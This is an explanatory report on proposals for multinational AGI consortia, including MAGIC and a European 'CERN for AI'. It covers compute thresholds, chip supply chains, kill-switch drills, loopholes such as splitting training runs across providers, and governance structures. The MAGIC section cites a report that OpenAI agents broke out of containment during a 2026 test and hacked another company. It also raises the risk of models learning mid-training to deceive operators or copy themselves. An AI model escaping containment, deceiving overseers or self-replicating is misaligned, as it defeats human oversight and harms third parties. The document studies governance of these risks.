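# Proposals for multinational AGI consortia and how they would govern access to compute

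## What a multinational AI consortium would control

A multinational AGI consortium is a proposed organisation through which several governments would jointly build or control the most advanced artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. No such organisation exists, so the material to study is mostly proposals, along with the record of the older institutions they are modelled on.

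Three designs come up most often. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. A "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics organisation, would be a shared public laboratory with machines too expensive for most countries to buy alone. An "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, would be a joint venture whose members own shares and cast weighted votes.

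The proposals differ a good deal on whether a consortium would control computing hardware, the finished software, or what other people do with their own hardware.

### Training runs, compute and weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During a training run, which can take months, thousands of chips in a data centre pass text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

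"Compute" refers both to chips and to the amount of arithmetic they do. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most non-whole numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The difference matters for regulation because a developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer.

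The technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms, and skilled people are needed to combine them. Nearly all proposals for controlling AI start with the chips that provide compute.

Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so someone can copy them at almost no cost and the original holder may never notice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is unusually easy to govern because chips are physical objects. Its argument has three parts: a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply, which is hard to hide; sellers can refuse to supply chips; and inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the nonprofit Epoch AI. A site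 running 100,000 of them therefore needs about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs, and three firms make most of the specialised memory. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI finds that five large cloud and internet companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, a government that wants to restrict chips would have to deal with only a few firms.

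Some chips still evade controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and analysts use it as a common measure of computing capacity.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Huawei also has its own manufacturing chain outside TSMC. Data centres are harder to detect from outside than their size suggests. Epoch AI looks for them with satellite images and building permits, but its data set covers only about 26% of global AI computing capacity (Cottier, *Largest AI Data Center*, 2026). Inspectors with legal powers should do much better, but nobody has yet tried inspections on this scale.

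Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in two years, and a fixed legal limit will get weaker every year. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the limit over time. Some dangerous models may also be small from the start. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised military AI, which rules about large-scale compute would probably not cover.

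### Three separate powers

A consortium could hold three different powers over advanced AI, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

Permission to train is the power to allow or forbid a training run anywhere, including on machines the consortium does not own. This is by far the most ambitious of the three, since it only works if member states police the companies on their own territory. Existing cloud providers make it more feasible, because they could refuse to run a job. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these providers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains.

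Allocating compute means choosing which projects run on the consortium's own machines. Any laboratory has to do this when researchers request more computing time than it has. Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" more broadly, for any influence over which AI systems get built, when and by whom, and they count a joint international megaproject as one example. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes scheduling work on the consortium's machines from regulating AI development worldwide.

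The consortium would decide how to release the finished model. It could keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders send in requests, give copies to member governments, or publish the weights for everyone. These options differ mainly in how reversible they are. The consortium could stop accepting requests at any time, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

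A body can have one of these powers without the others. Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing resources for work on reducing AI's risks. The project would control allocation, because it would decide whose experiments run on its machines. It could not stop a company from training a model, because Ho and colleagues give control of inputs to a different organisation. Companies would also own most of the advanced models that the project's researchers study, and would still decide on their release. Ho and colleagues list getting access to those models as one of the project's main difficulties.

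American export controls, by contrast, limit who can train large models, and the officials who enforce them do not need to run any data centres.

Even if a consortium had complete power to permit or refuse very large single training runs, it would not control the compute that companies use for experiments and for serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between research and serving its users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute.

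### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

Proposals usually set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run needs approval or is illegal. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times as high as one of 10^24, because each step in the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

To turn these into hardware, assume that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Its theoretical peak is higher. Cottier gives about 2 × 10^15 for 8-bit arithmetic, and since doubling the precision roughly halves the speed, the peak for the more precise 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of that lower peak is a reasonable working figure. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

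4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day.

Dividing a run's total by this number gives its size in chip-days. The estimates for individual models below come from Epoch AI, except the one for Grok 4, which comes from the institute's summary of its findings.

| Threshold or model | FLOP | H100 chip-days | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit suggested for MAGIC | 10^24 | 29,000 | 7 hours |
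| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 290,000 | 3 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 610,000 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 million | 19 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.3 million | 43 days |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 13 million | 133 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 14 million | 145 days |
| A limit of 10^27 | 10^27 | 29 million | 290 days |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to running about 1,000 H100 chips for a month. At the H100's release price of $34,000, those chips cost $34 million, which many companies and some universities can afford. GPT-4, which was already on sale when the MAGIC paper appeared, used about twenty times as much compute as the 10^24 limit. Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 290 days. Those chips would cost $3.4 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

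The estimates are only moderately reliable. Epoch AI grades the Grok-3 figure as high-precision, GPT-4's as low-precision and Claude Opus 4's as speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates the figure from the model's benchmark scores, which gives results that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method for reasoning models, which use a lot of extra compute when answering. The list of individual models also stops in mid-2025.

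Newer figures are scarce. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its summary, although it also reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, compute doubles about every five months, so someone should have passed 10^27 FLOP some time ago. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked its forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least that much compute before June 2027. Developers may have been using their compute for other things, or one of them may have passed 10^27 FLOP and published too little for outsiders to tell. The second possibility would be a bigger problem for a treaty triggered by a FLOP count, because the count would have to come from the developers or from inspectors inside their data centres.

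A shortage of chips is certainly not the explanation. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a 10^27 run needs at least 200,000 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. On the assumptions above, the 2026 site could finish a 10^27 run in about 38 days if it did nothing else. The conversion agrees reasonably well with an independent calculation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site in December 2025 could do more than twenty GPT-4-scale runs a month, and the figures here give about eighteen.

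As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models. Grok-3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by early 2027. A limit that applies to one company when a treaty is signed may apply to the whole industry by the time the treaty takes effect.

### Where the idea came from

Early proposals for a joint laboratory were mainly meant to advance AI research, not to address its dangers. In a 2017 newspaper article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI, arguing that the field had stalled and that neither university groups nor companies would do the long-term work it needed. In 2018 European researchers founded CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories that wanted a similar central hub in Europe. Chatham House quotes one of CLAIRE's founders, Holger Hoos, describing a CERN for AI as a "beacon"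 for talent from around the world.

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards became head of the British government's AI taskforce, argued for moving the riskiest research into a controlled international institution without a profit motive. In May, three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that major governments might set up a joint project that existing efforts could join. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any effort above some threshold of capability or compute. Together, these two ideas cover most of what a consortium with control over permission to train would do, and OpenAI itself would have needed that permission.

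People kept using the label "CERN for AI" after this change of purpose, which made its meaning less clear. Darryl Wright, in a project for an AI governance course in late 2023, complained that it was often unclear whether advocates of a "CERN for AI" wanted to promote safety or more capable AI. The complaint seems fair, since the version that Chatham House discusses is a safety research institute that would probably not control the most capable systems, while Hogarth's proposal only makes sense if the institution does control them.

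In July 2023, Ho and ten co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities listed eight functions that international bodies might perform and grouped them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, much as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, control inputs such as compute, and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and spread access to them, with the vaccine alliance Gavi as one precedent. The fourth institution, the AI Safety Project, is the one they compare to CERN.

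This scheme separates the body that might build frontier AI from the body that might restrict everyone else's. The authors connect the two only loosely, by suggesting that states that accept the restrictions could get access to the Collaborative's technology in return. They are also quite unsure about building frontier AI. Their table lists it as "maybe" at best for every objective, and they worry that a Collaborative generous enough to be worth joining would spread dangerous systems along with useful ones. The MAGIC paper, published three months later, combines both functions in one regime, with a single laboratory that builds advanced AI and a ban on anyone else building it.

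## One authorised project for the whole world: the MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy and colleagues published the MAGIC paper in October 2023, a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It is only a few pages long, and some of the most important details are in footnotes. The paper notes that people disagree about the term AGI, and it quotes OpenAI's wording about systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work instead of offering its own definition. Its legal line is based on the amount of compute used in training.

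That autumn, Andrea Miotti, one of the three authors, wrote two more papers that answer some of the questions the MAGIC paper leaves open. *Taking control* (2023) makes recommendations to the governments attending the summit, although the PDF is now dated 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty.

### Why one facility

Under some proposals for regulating AI, auditors check a finished model for dangerous abilities, and a regulator then decides whether the company may release it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this comes too late, because a model's abilities can grow quickly during training. If a model learned halfway through a run how to deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers, auditors who arrived at the end might find the problem but could not have prevented it. Hausenloy and colleagues also point out that governments control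 biological weapons without waiting for somebody to build one first.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that overseers must watch a training run from the start and be able to stop it. They conclude that this requires a single facility and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else.

The first half of the argument has held up fairly well. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment during a test and hacked into another company, as Miotti recalls in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026). A developer can therefore cause harm just by measuring what its systems can do.

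The second half of the argument is weaker, because inspectors could sit in several companies' data centres with the power to stop a training run in any of them. The MAGIC proposal itself relies on national regulators to watch medium-sized runs in roughly this way. The paper later gives a better reason for a monopoly. Safer designs will probably be slower or less capable than unsafe ones, a disadvantage that AI safety researchers call the "safety tax", and competing companies will be tempted to avoid the safer designs. A developer without rivals could use them without falling behind.

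### How the ban would work

Signatory countries would order cloud providers to refuse any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, which is about what 1,000 H100 chips can do in a month. They think no country would need new monitoring at home, because providers already track the size of customers' jobs for business reasons. Countries would also verify each other's enforcement, perhaps by sending inspectors into data centres.

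A footnote describes two thresholds for training runs. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer's own government would monitor it closely, require it to report and audit it regularly. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", the run would be illegal by default. The paper gives a figure of 10^24 for the ban, so this is presumably the Horizon Threshold, and it gives no figure for the lower one.

Miotti's draft treaty sets the lower limit, which he renames the Danger Threshold, at 10^21 FLOP. A single server with eight H100s would reach that in less than four days. Many university groups and small companies would therefore come under regulation, even though he expects the great majority of AI work to carry on as before. In *Taking control* he adds that developers between the two limits would have to convince a regulator that their system is safe. The regulator could be national if MAGIC had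 certified it.

The cloud rule has obvious gaps. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to enforce the limit on itself. A developer could also rent from several providers at once and stay below the limit with each. The proposal does not specify how the limit applies to further training of an existing model. If only the new compute counts, a developer could use a series of legal runs to train a model with more total compute than the limit allows.

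Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the cloud rule would not be enough in the long run, since most buyers could purchase chips freely and nobody tracked them. They cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a leading model in 2023, and they expect that number to grow. Members would therefore keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. The restrictions would apply to countries that stayed out and to members that broke the rules.

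The MAGIC paper would ban training runs above the limit, while Miotti's draft treaty would also have states prohibit the possession and use of any system above it. GPT-4 was well over the limit, so every country that joined would have had to withdraw a product its citizens were already paying for. The draft also has a technical flaw that a one-line change could fix. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits, so on a literal reading most of a modern run would not count.

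Miotti also wanted governments to be able to stop AI systems in an emergency. The "kill switch" in *Taking control* is mostly a set of procedures. Officials would monitor developers for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and then order the developer or its cloud provider to halt a run or cut off access to a model. They would rehearse this every few months. In one suggested drill, the government would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

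All of this concerns permission to train, but MAGIC might also have some control over how compute is allocated. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank", a central pool of chips that people outside MAGIC could use remotely while MAGIC's staff monitored how much they used and for what. The footnote then discusses safety research outside MAGIC, such as studying how models work internally. Those researchers are presumably the intended users, though Hausenloy and colleagues do not quite say so.

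### What MAGIC would build, and in what order

MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Before they build a bigger one, Hausenloy and colleagues want them to develop a different kind of system, one that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits, and bring it up to the level of existing models. If the researchers could prove it safe, they would slowly make it more capable. Otherwise, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

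The paper describes another sequence when it discusses how members would benefit. In this one, MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It would share any medical discoveries with all members, which costs very little once the discovery exists. General-purpose systems would come later, if the earlier ones were safe enough. The paper does not explain how the two sequences fit together, but they are compatible, and both require MAGIC to pass a safety test before continuing.

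It is hard to say what would count as passing. Hausenloy and colleagues name two candidate designs. "Cognitive Emulation" would imitate the steps of human reasoning, so that the system has roughly human limits. The "Open Agency" model would separate the part of a system that models the world from the parts that plan and act. They are optimistic mainly because humans are intelligent and have not wiped themselves out, but they admit that there is little empirical evidence for such designs and that none of them could compete with an ordinary model given more compute.

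*Taking control* gives examples of what a developer might have to do: explain how its system reaches conclusions, make a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and prove that getting around its safeguards would cost more than a fixed sum, such as $100,000. Miotti wants regulators to set a numerical limit on risk, as the American nuclear regulator does for the extra cancer risk near a reactor. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that deceives its operators. Miotti writes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense.

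If that is still true, MAGIC would stop at its first step. The authors seem willing to accept this, since they say the aim is to build advanced AI as safely as possible, not as soon as possible. Governments that signed up could therefore be agreeing to what amounts to a worldwide ban and a research laboratory for years, perhaps decades.

### Who would decide that a model is safe

Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify a council, a voting rule or a body that would judge whether a model is "proven safe". They refer to systems "deemed to be sufficiently safe" and research that is "thoroughly vetted" without saying who would make those judgements. They also do not say who would admit projects to the compute bank. They say that MAGIC should lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, but its member governments might disagree about when to do so. The closest they come to a decision procedure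 is a list of criteria for hiring researchers: expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and a spread of nationalities.

The paper acknowledges that it leaves out political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing the ban, which is fair enough given its length. It also leaves out how MAGIC would reach its own decisions, but doesn't acknowledge this. That omission is more serious because the rest of the scheme depends on how those decisions are made.

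If every decision required unanimity, one cautious government could prevent MAGIC from building more capable models, which fits the proposal's priorities. But one government could also block a reduction in the compute limit. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues cite, outsiders could do ten times as much with the same legal allowance after a two-year deadlock. Majority voting would make it easier both to lower the limit and to go ahead with a risky model. MAGIC would probably need a high voting threshold for building more capable models and a low one for reducing the limit.

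Miotti's other papers go a little further. In *Taking control*, building may resume once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" have compelling evidence that they can do it safely. He does not say which leaders, or what happens if they disagree with the researchers. MAGIC would set the limit, though the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss it. MAGIC would also decide how much risk of human extinction is acceptable in commercial AI development.

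Under the draft treaty, an annual conference in Geneva would review the limit and an international agency, still to be negotiated, would adjust it. The articles on the conference and the agency contain no voting rule. The agency could lift the ban altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would therefore be judging its own work, and researchers who had spent years on a system would have an interest in finding it safe. The only existing body with a role is the UN Security Council, which would receive reports of suspected violations and where the United States and China each have a veto.

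### The costs the authors admit

Hausenloy and colleagues are fairly candid about the weaknesses of their plan, and most parts of the paper end with a note on limitations.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest of these to answer. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that lowering the limit to keep up with it may eventually become unviable. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about thirtyfold between October 2023 and October 2026. Someone could now build a model of GPT-4's ability without exceeding the original limit. To be as strict as it was in 2023, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s can do in nine days. By late 2029 it would have to be 10^21 FLOP, which one server can do in a few days. There are far too many servers of that size for inspectors to check them all, so lowering the limit would give MAGIC some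 extra years at most.

Hausenloy and colleagues also expect a single laboratory to make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and they accept that this would be harder to secure and control. A network would also make the missing decision procedure more of a problem, because someone would have to divide the compute among the laboratories and decide what to do when one wanted to continue work that another thought dangerous.

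Secrecy is another difficulty. Suppose MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more predictable model. If the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Staff would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, submit to monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing classified work. The site would be in a neutral and stable country, such as Singapore. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large secrets can be kept. The example is awkward because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb's design before the war ended.

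This level of security conflicts with the promise that every country can take part. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that most members enforce the limit on their own companies and receive a share of the benefits, but have no access to the laboratory. They think these countries would still join, for the economic gains and for their own safety. They also promise smaller states a meaningful influence over the direction of AI. A country with no access to the research could only have that influence through a vote, and they have not said whether it would get one.

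### From a joint builder to a ban

*Taking control* set a very ambitious timetable. A large country would impose a compute limit on its own companies, other governments would see a draft treaty six months after the summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year, by November 2024. No such treaty exists. Miotti continued the work at ControlAI, a nonprofit he founded and runs, and over the next three years he gradually dropped the joint AI developer from his proposals.

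*A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan by ControlAI's staff, has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions strong enough to keep the halt in place despite rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would lay the foundations for "transformative AI under human control". The plan includes a joint research body, GUARD. ControlAI's summary of the plan does not include decision rules for GUARD or specify who would decide when to move from one phase to the next.

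*A Narrow Path* relies less on compute limits because it would also forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems. When a reader objected that this was too broad, ControlAI replied that the rule covered only "found systems", meaning software produced by a mathematical search rather than written by a person. The reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, fits this description. Another reader thought the industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions as companies do.

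In October 2025, ControlAI joined scientists, politicians and religious leaders in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. As Hunt explains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), the signatories wanted work to stop until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The MAGIC paper sets a similar condition for resuming work, but it also designates an organisation to do the building afterwards.

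Miotti's 2026 articles call for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026), he argues that no technical solution for keeping it under human control is in sight. He proposes that countries ban superintelligence at home, verify each other's compliance, and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build it. In his September article, he asks a coalition of strong countries to do this and adds, "That does not mean a global regulator." He made the same demand that month in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

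Neither of the two longer articles mentions a joint laboratory. Miotti does not renounce MAGIC in them, and the 2025 statement does not rule out building superintelligence eventually. But MAGIC was supposed to regulate AI globally as well as build it, and he has now explicitly rejected a global regulator. On this evidence, he no longer campaigns for a joint laboratory.

Miotti has also narrowed the ban. In 2023 he wanted to stop every training run above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC. He now wants to stop superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of fully autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that nobody can control. Other AI development, including for defence, would continue. It is much easier to persuade a government to accept this. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill along these lines on 8 September 2026, and The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question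 of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament have urged the prime minister to support such legislation.

A ban on an ability is harder to enforce in advance than a ban on a quantity of compute. The MAGIC paper started from the observation that dangerous abilities can emerge midway through a training run, so an inspector cannot tell beforehand which runs will produce superintelligence. Regulators would still need a rule of thumb for deciding which runs to block, and compute is the most likely one. Miotti says control over chips would help verify the ban, but neither article gives a compute threshold.

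Without a joint builder, the proposal also offers less to people who want the benefits of advanced AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's June article, objects that restrictions could deprive the world of tools needed against pandemics, climate change and other threats. The MAGIC paper's consortium would have addressed this by working on medical breakthroughs first and sharing them with all its members. For such benefits, Miotti now has to rely on the AI systems that remain legal.

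*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* also proposes a joint builder, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. It would initially make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. Member states could also shut down the organisation's systems, mostly through collective off-switches but in extreme cases by acting alone.

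## A shared public laboratory: the CERN for AI proposals

Hausenloy and colleagues left open how MAGIC would make its decisions. People who want a CERN for AI can copy CERN itself, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has been choosing between competing experiments since the 1950s.

Member governments control CERN through its Council. Each country sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, according to an online summary of CERN's rules, *AI-relevant regulation*. The Council decides policy, the budget, the programme of activities and the medium-term plan, among other matters, according to a CERN governance briefing (2017). It also appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory. Some decisions need more than a simple majority. For example, under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, two-thirds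 of the members can drop a particular programme from the laboratory's basic programme if no state taking part in it votes against the change.

Individual experiments are approved differently. Physicists apply to one of several scientific committees once they know how much money, accelerator time, equipment and staff the experiment would need, according to CERN's *Experiment Committees*. The committee makes a recommendation, and the Research Board makes the final decision. The board also decides the accelerator schedules, according to CERN's *Research Board*. CERN's *Types of Members* states that the Director-General chairs the Research Board and that another director appoints most of the committees' chairs and members. Governments therefore decide what CERN can afford to build and run, but the laboratory's own managers decide who uses the machines, on the advice of other physicists.

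### One label for several institutions

There is much less agreement about what a CERN for AI would do. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), a report by the American research institute RAND, found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The report distinguishes five concepts, each of which captures a different part of what earlier writers had in mind. It proposes comparing their value using Porter's five forces, a checklist companies use to judge whether a market is worth entering. The checklist covers the strength of existing rivals, how easily new ones can appear, the alternatives customers have, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

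A laboratory that sold general-purpose models would do poorly on this checklist. It would have several richer rivals, have to outbid them for staff, and depend on the few firms that make chips. A laboratory for research that companies neglect, such as ways of checking how a model reaches its answers, would face less competition. But its main customers would be governments, and it would depend on their subsidies.

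Some proposals that use the label closely resemble MAGIC. The Future of Life Institute (2024) summarises one that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, while a separate international agency supervised how that facility shared its models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a forum post that argues for an international inspectorate instead, discusses a merger of the leading companies during a pause in development, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them, and a safety research centre. A reply to the post, written with Anthropic's model Claude, reports that the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the name.

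The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has an unusually detailed proposal for a new European laboratory that would eventually build models as advanced as those of the leading companies.

### What the money would buy

In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre start from Europe's shortage of computing power. They counted about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from older generations, in the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. They estimated that a competitive laboratory would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, including about 25 billion for data centres.

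According to Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", on at most five campuses with fast connections between them, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two B200 chips, and a B200 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the total is equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI's figure for the largest single data centre in May 2026 was 760,000, so the estimate has held up well.

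If all the campuses worked on one model, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Within about 40 minutes, the run would pass the compute limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for everyone outside MAGIC, so a country could not sensibly join both organisations.

The budget would pay for only one generation of hardware. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre's second and longer report, notes that AI chips last about four years and calls for long-term commitments like those of CERN's members, who promise to pay for at least seven years. The laboratory would spend a little over 8 billion euros a year on data centres, compared with the 80 billion dollars that, according to the report, Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

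They answer that money has become less decisive. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just produced a strong model with relatively modest resources, mainly through better methods in the later stages of training. This is a reasonable argument that a newcomer could catch up for a while, but a less convincing one that it would stay level, since richer companies can apply the same methods with more chips.

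Petropoulos and colleagues would also give the laboratory a different aim from that of the companies. It would work on "trustworthy" general-purpose AI, meaning systems whose behaviour people can understand and rely on. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to fundamental research on this problem. The rest would go to building large models with the resulting methods, to applications such as managing electricity grids, and to hardware.

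### From an open call to a running programme

Despite the CERN name, Petropoulos and colleagues take most of the research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA gives individual programme directors a large budget and a lot of freedom for a few years at a time. The European laboratory's selection procedure closely follows that of ARIA, a similar agency Britain founded in 2023.

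A programme would begin with an open call for proposals or an area the laboratory had already defined. The successful applicant would become a Programme Director on probation, with three months to work out a strategy, a list of the resources needed, measures of success and checkpoints. The Director of Research would appoint a Programme Panel of independent experts from several disciplines. The panel would help improve the plan during those three months and then formally recommend whether to approve it.

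Five directors would lead the laboratory and make the decision. One of them, the Executive Director, could overrule and dismiss the others.

The leadership would assign each approved programme to a security tier. Most programmes in the lower tier would run as networks of universities, companies and institutes across Europe, with the Programme Director awarding grants and coordinating the work. In the upper tier, an in-house team would usually do all the work at a secure site, with very little outside collaboration. AI for cybersecurity is a typical upper-tier programme, because an attacker could use the same advances. Programmes would last five to seven years, and the panel would review them along the way.

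Proposals would have to fit the laboratory's mission, aim for very large gains, and address something that universities and companies would probably not tackle on their own. Petropoulos and colleagues would be content if about one programme in ten reached its goal. This is a sensible standard for high-risk research, but it makes poor choices of programme hard to detect, because most programmes would be expected to fail even if the panels chose well.

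The panel's members would spend three months helping a Programme Director with a plan and then have to judge it, which is awkward. CERN partly avoids this problem by having applicants develop a proposal before a committee sees it. A second panel that had not worked on the plan could make the final recommendation, though this would add a few weeks.

Petropoulos and colleagues also do not describe a procedure for dividing resources among approved programmes. Apart from the reserved quarter, they leave the division to the leadership's discretion. At CERN, the Research Board's control of the accelerator schedules matters as much as its power to approve experiments, because approval is of little use to a physicist without machine time. Two approved AI programmes could easily need the same 100,000 chips in the same month. The Executive Director would presumably decide between them, and would therefore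 have more power over compute allocation than anyone else in the scheme.

### What the three boards decide

Three boards would be separate from the leadership. One of them, the Member Representative Board, would consist of politicians from the member countries and have the final say on the largest questions. Each country would nominate one representative, and the board would have to approve the nominee by supermajority. The weight of a country's vote would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat as a tie-breaker, though ties would be rare under weighted voting and wouldn't matter for decisions that need a supermajority.

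The Mission Alignment Board and the Scaling and Deployment Board would mostly give advice. The first would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its findings, which the managers could not alter. The second, made up of independent experts, would advise on building and releasing larger models. The politicians would appoint the first members of both boards and approve their successors.

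| Decision | Who prepares it or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a programme | Programme Panel and Mission Alignment Board | Leadership |
| A programme's security tier | Nobody specified | Leadership |
| Significant steps in scaling up or releasing models | Scaling and Deployment Board | Member Representative Board |
| Safety and security rules | Leadership with the Scaling and Deployment Board | Member Representative Board |
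| New checks as AI becomes more powerful | Mission Alignment Board | Member Representative Board, perhaps with the Executive Director |
| Appointing or replacing the Executive Director | Nobody specified | Member Representative Board |
| Strategic changes and expansion | An existing member, who sponsors a new applicant | All full members and the founders, by supermajority |

Two of these arrangements look weak. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules, share responsibility with the Director of Security for applying them every day, and then audit how well the laboratory had applied them, so it would be auditing its own work. The Mission Alignment Board could do this audit instead, since it would already be auditing other parts of the laboratory.

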